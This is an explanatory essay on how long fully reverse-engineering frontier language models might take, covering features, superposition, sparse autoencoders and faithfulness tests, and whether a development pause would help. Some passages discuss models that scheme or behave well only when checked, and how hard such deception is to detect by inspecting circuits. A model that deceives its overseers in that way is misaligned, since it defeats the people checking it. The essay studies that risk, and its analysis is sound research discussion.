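# How long it would take to fully reverse-engineer frontier AI models, and whether a multi-year pause could provide the time

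## What is mechanistic interpretability, and why would anyone pause AI development for it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to identify the network's internal parts and work out what each one does. Most of them now study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the semi-formal notation programmers use to sketch a program for human readers. Fully reverse-engineering a model means producing such an account of its whole computation, not only selected behaviours, in a form people can check and use. Nobody has done this for a frontier model, meaning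 one of the most capable models of its time.

One argument for pausing AI development is that it would let our understanding of the models catch up. A pause here means an agreed or imposed halt, or a strong slowing, in the development of more capable models. To judge the argument, readers need to know what there is to understand inside a model and why it is hard to understand.

### Numbers that nobody wrote

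Engineers write the software that runs a language model, but no one chooses the numbers that determine what the model does with a sentence. A large model has billions or even trillions of these numbers, called parameters or weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with random values because they don't know in advance which ones would be good. They then have the network predict the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network writes fluently.

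Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the founders of the field, contrasts neural networks with ordinary software in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A programmer with a goal writes source code, then compiles it into a binary that a machine can run. With a neural network, Olah says, the training objective turns directly into parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Interpretability researchers want to recover something that does the job of the missing source code. Olah suspects that for any interesting network this is harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. He thinks it is very hard but not impossible.

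### One prompt, followed through

A good language model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so that model can be used to show what happens between the prompt and the answer. Like other current language models, it is a transformer, a design that alternates two kinds of processing step.

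The software first cuts the sentence into about ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and training has fixed a list of 4,096 numbers for each one. Every position in the sentence starts with the list for its token. These lists then pass through 32 layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers.

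Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Its 32 attention heads work in parallel, and each copies a weighted blend of numbers from earlier positions to the current one. Without attention, the last position, which holds "is", would contain nothing about Dallas. The second stage, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately with 14,336 neurons. Roughly, each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, damps the result if it is negative, and adds a pattern scaled by that result to the stream. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list at the last position into a score for each of the 128,000 tokens, and the scores become probabilities.

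The parameters are the same for every prompt, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way, depend on the prompt. The MLP neurons alone produce 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 activations per token, or about 4.6 million for the Dallas sentence. Researchers can record all of them without damaging the network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they could not tell from the raw numbers alone whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

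In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied that question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They found evidence that the model does take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from "Texas" plus "capital" to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. When they replaced the activity representing Texas with the activity that represents California in a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

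*ADAG* (2026) reports similar figures for Llama 3.1 8B on a slightly reworded version of the Dallas question. Intervening on a group of components labelled "western state capitals" left "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 per cent, so that group hardly matters here. Intervening on the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7 per cent, while "Oklahoma" reached 22.1 per cent. Altering the group that prepares the name of a capital city made the model answer "Texas" 93.4 per cent of the time, naming the correct state instead of its capital.

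### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers call the "activity standing for Texas" a feature, which is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that stands for one property or concept. Just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers define an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a feature is present to the extent that the arrow points in the feature's direction. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists some features that are active on the Dallas sentence. One responds to Texas and its cities and counties. Another responds to the small words that come before place names and makes the names of capitals more likely. A third responds to "capital" in the sense of money, though this meaning doesn't help answer the question.

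Features have proved hard to define strictly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and commits to none. Defining features as properties that humans can understand would exclude anything a model has learned that humans have not, such as a chemical regularity in protein folding. Olah told his audience that he had no "super compelling definition" either. The lack of a strict definition does little harm to everyday research, but it weakens any claim to have found all of a model's features.

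The work would be far easier if each neuron stood for one feature. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. The dimensions could be two neurons, and the features could be "Texas", "jazz" and "tax law". Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for jazz and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax law. When several features are present, their directions add up. We can read a feature back by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the two products,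 and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout: Texas | Readout: jazz | Readout: tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jazz | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Texas and jazz | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readout is exact, although neuron 1 responds to all three features and its value alone would be hard to interpret. When two are present, each appears at half its true strength because their directions partly cancel, an effect researchers call interference. When all three are present, the directions cancel completely, and no readout method could distinguish the result from having no features present.

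The arrangement works only because most features are rare. If each of the three appeared independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more would appear together in about three texts out of ten thousand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the effect of rarity in small networks they trained. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important when all five were common, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a list of 4,096 numbers may hold many more than 4,096 features. Researchers have to separate these features, most often with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

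Researchers disagree about how misleading individual neurons are in practice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to their subjects and found that about a hundred plain neurons were enough to control its behaviour, as compact a set as with autoencoder features. This is encouraging for narrow tasks, but it doesn't show what else those neurons do on other text, which a complete account would also have to cover.

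Identifying features doesn't explain how a model uses them together. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one identifiable computation, like the steps from Dallas to Austin. Olah's favourite examples come from an image-recognition network, where a car detector takes input from a window detector for the upper part of the picture and a wheel detector for the lower part. The weights between these detectors become about as readable as a line of code once one knows what they connect.

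### The argument for a pause

Put as premises, the case runs as follows.

1. Tests of a model's behaviour cannot rule out that it has hidden dangerous aims.
2. A complete account of its internal computation could rule them out.
3. Such an account will take years to produce.
4. At the present pace, much more powerful models may arrive first.

Therefore the work needs added time, and a pause could supply it.

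The first premise is almost impossible to deny as worded. Testers can try only a finite number of prompts, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in 2021 that developers and users were still discovering unknown capabilities and problem behaviours years after a large model had finished training. A deceptive model would also behave well precisely when someone is checking. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, since the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it. The unstated assumption is that the danger must be ruled out entirely. Society accepts many machines on weaker assurances. If a mixture of tests, monitoring and partial internal evidence could make the risk low enough, the case for demanding completeness would be much weaker, so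 this premise is examined together with the question of whether full reverse engineering would be the best use of the extra years.

Premise 2 expresses the hope that drew many people into the field. Olah would like to be able to say that a model "will never deliberately do X" in any situation, because none of its features takes part in deliberately doing X. He calls this aim wild and says it is nowhere near achieved. Superposition is a direct obstacle, since researchers can easily miss a direction that becomes active once in a hundred million words, and that direction may be the one that matters. Amodei raises a second difficulty against his own side. Suppose researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model. "So what?" he asks. Somebody would still have to recognise a dangerous aim among millions of harmless parts. Whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as fully understanding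 a model.

The third premise depends on how large a complete list of features would have to be, how much work one circuit takes, how fast the field has moved since 2020, and how many years researchers expect the task to take. Amodei's bet of five to ten years was on a reliable diagnostic tool, which is less demanding than a complete account. AI systems might also do most of the work, which links the third premise to the fourth. If more capable models would make the task short, halting their development would also hold back the tools for it.

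Anthropic is a leading developer, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) supports premise 4, acknowledging that understanding of AI's inner workings "lags far behind" progress in capabilities. Amodei thought that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Comparing the field's speed since 2020 with the researchers' own forecasts shows how far behind it is likely to finish. The conclusion also requires a pause long enough to matter, with the people, computers and access to models that would let researchers use it, and none of the four premises establishes this. Whether a pause would be long enough depends on how much time the proposed slowdowns offer.

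People can accept much of this without supporting a pause. Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work, but in 2025 he doubted that any slowdown was possible given the economic value of AI, and asked for faster research instead. He thought every partial advance was worth having, which removes the need to wait for a complete account. Interpretability also has uses unrelated to hidden aims, since it could help banks explain mortgage decisions where the law requires it, or help biologists see what a model has learned from DNA.

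People might also want a pause for reasons other than interpretability, such as giving legislatures time to write rules, limiting misuse, or softening the effect on jobs. They would still want it if reverse engineering turned out to be hopeless, and might even want it more.

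## What would count as having fully understood a model?

A record of every multiplication inside a language model would describe its whole computation without error, but it would not help anyone find out whether the model deceives its users. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's aim as "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. Being intelligible conflicts with being faithful, because an account must leave out details to be simple enough for people to use, and each omission can make it wrong. The proposed definitions of full understanding differ mostly in how much they let an account leave out.

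### Finish lines, from strictest to loosest

The strictest standard comes from ordinary engineering. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an article in If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could truthfully have said of every number in the program, and every number it produced while running, "This number means the following thing, and nothing else, and we know that." They could also have predicted, with some confidence, what would happen if someone changed a number.

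The same page describes a success that falls well short of this. Many language models, when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, used to answer 9.11. Researchers at the lab Transluce found that the parts of a small Llama model most active on the word "bigger" in that question included some that usually responded to the September 11 attacks, to dates or to Bible verses. If the two numbers are dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that knowing roughly what millions of parts relate to is different from knowing everything about one of them. He and Soares put all interpretability work so far at less than a thousandth of the Deep Blue standard, though they admit they did not calculate that figure.

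The standard may be impossible to meet literally, because a single number may have no meaning of its own. In the three-feature example above, neuron 1 had the value 0.5 when Texas and jazz were both present, and that 0.5 stood for neither of them. If superposition is common, meanings belong to features rather than single numbers, so engineers would have to say what each feature means and how the numbers encode it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against working at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential works wants to hear about gears, and even an accurate lecture on quantum fields won't help.

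Enumerative safety is the proposal to list every feature of a model and check that none is dangerous. It requires less knowledge of each part than the Deep Blue standard but still has to cover every part. Elhage, Hume and colleagues set out the idea in their 2022 work on superposition, and Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, links it to his hope of ruling out a behaviour in every situation. Machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar inputs, which is little evidence of how a model will behave on a strange input where it might misbehave. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^51 different ten-token prompts. But if everything a model does passes through its features, and the features form a definite list (which researchers dispute), then someone with the whole list could check it instead of every prompt.

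Researchers would need to show that no deception feature helps determine what the model tells its user. Finding such a feature would not be alarming in itself, since a model has to represent deception somehow to summarise a spy novel.

A claim to have fully understood a model has to cover all its features, because a sample can miss a rare one. Suppose that scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, changed one circuit in a hundred. A researcher who examined 300 circuits at random, and could recognise a changed one, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If scheming changed one in a million, the chance would be 0.03 per cent. A full list of features would also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

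Some researchers doubt that even a full list would be enough. In a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, defended the field against two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. But he was pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would need something like 99.9 per cent of a model explained. Greenblatt argued that even if researchers explained 100 per cent and held a huge program in which every variable made sense to a human reader, the variables could still interact in ways nobody foresaw, and the interactions could amount to scheming. He thought it unlikely that interpretability, even if it went well, would make him cut his odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A cut of that size would take someone from 20 per cent to about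 2 per cent, which is a large improvement but not the certainty that premise 2 of the argument for a pause requires.

A looser definition comes from a forum comment on what "very ambitious success" would look like. It has three steps:

1. Divide the model into parts such that researchers can build a very good understanding of almost any part picked at random.
2. Put these explanations together into an understanding of the whole.
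3. Query that understanding to answer the questions people care about.

The random choice in step 1 matters because researchers mostly publish explanations of parts they chose because they looked promising. The explanations count as "very good" if someone could use them to build a model as capable as the original would have been with 90 per cent of its training computation. This assumes that the missing tenth is no more important, bit for bit, than the rest, which is reasonable if it is random clutter but wrong if it includes a hidden aim.

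The loosest definition of full understanding requires only robust arguments, not certainty. In December 2025 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the pursuit of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* but conceded that the field has no watertight definition of it. The first reply to the post suggests progressively weaker ones. Full understanding might mean that a person can answer any question about the model, that they can answer any one question given plenty of time, or that they can give good heuristic arguments. Such arguments make an answer likely without ruling out every exception, much as an engineer argues that a bridge will hold.

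The reply's author became less hopeful about heuristic arguments after two findings. Some attention heads push against the answer that the rest of the model favours. Models also show self-repair: when researchers disable one component, others compensate. Both findings make it risky to infer how the whole model behaves from one part. The author also asks why anyone would still call this goal ambitious, since by this point it looks like pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever internal evidence helps with a concrete safety task and does not aim at a complete account.

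### How researchers measure the distance

All of these definitions need a test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model really computes. An explanation can sound right and still be wrong, so researchers test it by intervening on the model. One of the most demanding methods is Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one could swap without changing the model's behaviour. Applied to the Dallas prompt, it would work roughly like this:

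1. Write the explanation as a diagram. One part of the network works out the state from the city. A later part combines the state with "capital" and produces the answer. Nothing else matters.
2. Work out which swaps the diagram permits. If the first part carries only the state, its activations for Dallas should be interchangeable with its activations for Houston. Parts that supposedly don't matter should do equally well with activations from any prompt, even one about jazz.
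3. Make all the permitted swaps together and run the network.
4. Repeat this over many prompts and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

If the first part also carried something about Dallas itself that later layers needed, the Houston swap would make the answer worse. The two-step explanation would probably get less than a perfect score in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut in that model from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

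Simpler tests set a part's output to zero or to its average. This can give the network values that never normally occur, and it can also make an important part look useless. If part C takes over whenever part B outputs zero, then setting B's output to zero doesn't change the network's answers. Replacing B's output with an ordinary one from a different prompt doesn't trigger C, so the answers get worse and the researcher learns that B matters.

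An explanation can pass the test without being intelligible. A giant table with the model's output for every possible input would pass perfectly, but it would not help anyone understand how the model works. Because the comparison uses averages, an explanation can also pass while missing what the model does on one prompt in a million.

Researchers often report the result as loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The baseline is the loss when predictions are unrelated to the text, which researchers can measure by pairing the model's predictions with the wrong texts.

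**Loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − loss of the original model)**

Invented but simple numbers show how to read it:

| System | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 0% |
| The model, with the explanation in place of its real workings | 2.4 | 95% |
| An older, weaker model | 2.2 | 97.5% |
| The model itself | 2.0 | 100% |

The explanation scores (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2) = 95 per cent, but it predicts text less well than the older model does. Most of the score comes from easy abilities, such as basic grammar, that weak models also have. The abilities that worry people may be in the last few per cent.

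Greenblatt made this argument about real models. He roughly calculated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent would perform no better than GPT-3.5, so he wanted about 99 per cent for large models. Nanda called the point compelling but disagreed with the threshold. He thought the difference that matters for safety is in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets things right and GPT-3.5 doesn't, so researchers could study those directly. He also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy interventions rather than wrong explanations. Both of Nanda's points are fair, but researchers who study only the crucial places have to know where they are, and a complete explanation was supposed to remove that need.

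The explanations available in 2023 scored far below 99 per cent. Nanda's best example of a component explained across all kinds of text was one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The head mostly lowers the probability of repeating a word that has already appeared, which is called copy suppression. That description recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40 per cent. Induction heads, which are among the field's best-known discoveries, continue a pattern the model has seen earlier in the text. Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimated that strict induction accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of what these heads contribute.

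Researchers can test the label on a single feature in a similar way, by replacing real activations with simulated ones. Someone writes a label describing when the feature is active, such as "Texas and its cities". A person or another model then uses only that label to predict the feature's strength on each token of new text. The researcher puts the predicted values into the running model in place of the real ones and measures how much worse the model performs.

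This catches labels that are true but too vague. Nanda and his colleagues had found several neurons in the same model that respond to French text. Greenblatt worried that they couldn't all have the same function. A simulation based on the label "French" would give all of them the same value throughout a French paragraph, and the model's predictions would get worse if it relies on the differences between them.

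Gross and colleagues (2024) measure understanding of a model by the length of a proof about its accuracy. A tiny network that receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Someone who understands nothing about the network can still prove how accurate it is by running them all. If a researcher discovers that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it, it may be enough to compare each number with every other, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 checks, plus a worst-case allowance for anything the explanation leaves out. Better understanding shortens the proof, and more faithful understanding reduces the allowance, which brings the guaranteed accuracy closer to the real accuracy. A proof also covers inputs nobody thought to try. For a language model with 10^51 ten-token prompts, running every input is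 infeasible, so any guarantee would have to come from understanding the model.

All of these tests have flaws, but Gao doesn't think the flaws are what hold the field back. The strongest metrics he and his colleagues can think of give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers use weaker ones in order to see any progress. Even his team's recent work on sparse circuits, which he considers slightly stricter than earlier work, replaces activations with averages and falls short of full causal scrubbing. He also thinks researchers have an incentive to avoid harsher tests, because their published results would probably look less impressive.

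The field could score zero here and still have learned something, because a test that gives no partial credit would score a half-finished explanation the same as a worthless one. But a zero does mean that nobody can say what percentage of a frontier model researchers have explained, so anyone forecasting when the work will be finished must do so without that number.

### Does a usable account exist at all?

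According to the complexity objection, better tests won't help because no account of such a detailed system could be both complete and small enough for people to grasp. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this case. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would be under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could have built something far simpler in the first place. The article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

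Its best argument is that a summary of a model leaves out the exceptions first. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

In the reply under Gao's post, someone in the field who likes most of the research Gao defends reaches a similar conclusion. They argue that reality is very detailed, that AI models inherit much of that detail, and that a human mind can't contain it all.

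This rules out any definition on which one person holds the whole account in mind. It is a much weaker objection to an account that people store elsewhere and consult. According to the forum comment with the three steps, explanations will probably be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model. Its estimate for a trillion-parameter model is at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, which would take a full-time reader more than three years. That estimate counts only one bit per parameter. Developers commonly store 16, which would raise the total to 1.6 billion words and the reading time to more than fifty years. People would use such an account as they use a national archive, without reading it from beginning to end. The argument that a short explanation would imply a simpler model doesn't apply to an account this long.

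Olah adds that the account could have structure. A database with millions of entries is still understandable if its entries follow a pattern, and features often seem to come in families. For example, some language models have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. If a model had such features for 50,000 words in 100 languages, one sentence and two lists would describe all five million. People could then reason mostly about families and examine single features and circuits only to check a claim, just as programmers rarely read machine code but can when they need to. Olah hopes models will turn out this way, but he expects superposition to hide much of the structure. Somebody would also still have to confirm that all five million features follow the rule, because an exception could be important.

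The reply to Gao also contains an objection to the stored account. Suppose a person looks up the relevant pages and concludes that the model won't lie about its test results. To be certain, the person also has to know that nothing on the other pages overturns that conclusion, so a perfect answer to one question depends on the entire account. A computer could search the other pages, but then people would be trusting its search instead of their own understanding. Causal scrubbing and proofs could reduce how much trust is needed, if someone could make them work at that scale.

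How long the account would have to be depends on why current explanations simplify models so little. With existing methods, researchers who insist on recovering 99 per cent of the loss have to include a large fraction of the model in the circuit. Rohin Shah and John Wentworth disagreed about the reason in comments under the 2023 debate. Shah guessed that models really are that messy, so better methods wouldn't remove the problem at that standard. Wentworth thought the methods were still primitive. Extra years of research could shorten the account a great deal if Wentworth is right, but if Shah is right, researchers could use those years well and still end up with an account not much simpler than the model.

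## How large would a complete list of a model's features have to be?

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, or how to tell when a list of them is complete. Researchers can only extrapolate from the lists they have made so far with sparse autoencoders. By one extrapolation, the list for a single layer of a large model could need a billion entries, which would take up about twenty times as much space as the model itself. There are also reasons to doubt that a definite list exists.

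### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that researchers train on another model's activations. They record the activations at one point in that model, such as the residual stream halfway through, while that model processes billions of tokens of text. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a much longer list of candidate features, called the feature dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Anthropic used on one of its commercial models.

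The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present:

**fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)**

Here x is the set of activations, wᵢ is a set of weights that detects feature i, and bᵢ is a number added to raise or lower the result. ReLU is the step that replaces a negative result with zero. Apart from bᵢ, this is the same calculation as the readout in the earlier example with Texas, jazz and tax law.

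The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

**x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ**

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, n is the number of entries in the dictionary, and c is a constant. Training adjusts the detectors and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the recorded activations:

**loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)**

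The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the rebuilt activations differ more from the real ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and λ sets its weight. ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of a feature's direction. Without this factor, the autoencoder could keep the penalty low by making the strengths small and the directions long.

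An autoencoder has to learn the directions that we knew in advance in the three-feature example, and it isn't given a list of concepts such as Texas. When a dictionary has more entries than the activations have dimensions, many combinations of entries can rebuild the same activations. The penalty favours combinations with few entries, on the assumption that only a few of a model's features are present at once. After training, people or other models read the text that makes an entry active and write a label for it.

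The penalty causes the autoencoder to underestimate how strongly features are present, because reducing every strength a little also reduces the penalty. This effect is called shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Other designs also address shrinkage. A Gated autoencoder calculates separately whether a feature is present and how strongly. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK performed best overall in the OpenAI team's comparisons, although Gated came close.

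A problem that matters more for very long lists is that many entries stop activating on any text during training. These dead entries waste the computation spent on them. Gao and his colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of entries die when they did nothing to prevent it. They then started each detector as a copy of its feature's direction and added a loss term that trains dead entries to predict whatever the live ones have missed. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the entries in their largest dictionary were dead.

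### From 512 entries to 34 million

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of neuron activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. When they replaced the real activations with the output of a 4,096-entry dictionary, they recovered 79 per cent of the loss, relative to a baseline that set the neurons to zero. The largest dictionary, which had 32 times as many entries and was trained with a low sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5 per cent. The team expected each further gain to require more features than the last.

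At that point it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for thousands of recognisable things. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, though they had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed that feature at ten times its highest observed strength, the model described itself as the bridge. OpenAI's dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 followed within weeks.

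| Model and dictionary | Entries | Dead | Live entries (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary had half as many entries as Anthropic's largest but more live ones, because fewer of them died. Both teams counted an entry as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens, so some of the dead entries may have stood for very rare concepts.

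Even the largest Sonnet dictionary was clearly incomplete. When asked, the model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the dictionary had a feature for each borough. They gave the model a prompt naming the borough, took the five most active features, had a model write explanations of them, and asked a person whether any explanation was specific to that borough. They found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

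A dictionary may still capture a concept that has no entry of its own. The same team pointed out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. But someone searching the list for "New York City" wouldn't find it.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much their feature dictionary for GPT-4 misses by replacing the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on loss recovered, the usual measure, which compares the result with setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues preferred the first figure because zeroing the activations damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

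### Why rare concepts decide the length

Templeton and colleagues also looked at which concepts get an entry. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each appeared in training text. Elements named often almost always had a feature, while those named rarely usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it appeared slightly less than once per n tokens, where n is the dictionary's number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that was a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

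A likely reason is that training minimises the average reconstruction error. An entry for the word "city" improves the reconstruction of many thousands of samples, while an entry for an obscure element improves very few. The pattern also fits Zipf's law, a common regularity in which the nth most frequent item is about 1/n as frequent as the first. Under that law, the millionth feature is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, so finding concepts ten times rarer requires a list ten times as long.

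By this rough estimate, a dictionary needs about a billion live entries to have a good chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would take more than five years to read a billion tokens, but models train on trillions, so each of these concepts would appear in the training text thousands of times. A check meant to rule out every dangerous feature therefore has to cover them.

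The example below shows what a list of a billion entries would involve for one layer of a model whose residual stream is 10,000 numbers wide. It assumes an illustrative cost of one cent per label.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion × (10,000 for the detector + 10,000 for the direction) | 20 trillion |
| Storage | 2 bytes per parameter | 40 terabytes |
| Training text | OpenAI's 40 billion tokens, increased in proportion to the entries | 2.4 trillion tokens |
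| Writing labels | 1 billion × $0.01 | $10 million |
| Testing each label on one passage | 1 billion × $0.125 to $0.25 | $125–250 million |

At 20 trillion parameters, this dictionary would be 20 times as large as a model with one trillion. Training it would also take more computation than training the model. The computation needed is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens, which gives 20 trillion × 2.4 trillion for the dictionary. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its total would be 1 trillion × 15 trillion, about a third as much. The dictionary would also cover only one layer, and a model this size might have a hundred. Neighbouring layers share many features, so a well-designed method wouldn't need a hundred times the computation. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless expected that finding all the features of Sonnet would take much more computation than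 was used to train it. They called this untenable and said the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

The training text might not have to grow so fast. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train their GPT-4 autoencoders until they stopped improving grew more slowly than the number of entries, with an exponent of 0.65. At that rate, a billion entries would need about 570 billion tokens. But they said this relationship must stop holding at some size, because otherwise each entry would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. Both teams suggested splitting a dictionary into specialised sections and running only the relevant ones on each token, which would reduce the computation but not the number of entries.

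The range of testing prices comes from a 2023 calculation by Bricken and colleagues. They considered a test in which a large model predicts a feature's strength on every token from the feature's label alone. At 2023 prices, testing 100,000 features this way on one passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Cheaper models could greatly reduce that cost, but one passage isn't enough. A random passage of that length has about a four-in-a-million chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, so for nearly all rare features the test would show only that the feature is inactive when its concept is absent. Before running the test, researchers would have to find passages where each rare feature is active.

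Cheap labels may also be wrong, because labellers usually look at the text that activates a feature most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside researcher, warns that this gives a false sense of security, because when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Weak activations often come from other landmarks or other places in San Francisco. In an earlier OpenAI study, the label "stop" scored well even though it was far too broad for its feature, which responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues expected such errors to get worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

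A billion is not a measured figure, and the real number could be lower. The same notes cite theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of the width of its residual stream. For a width of 10,000, that is 100 million times an unknown constant. This could still be consistent with a billion, but it suggests there is some limit. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate for Sonnet. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and they weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

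### Is there a definite list to find?

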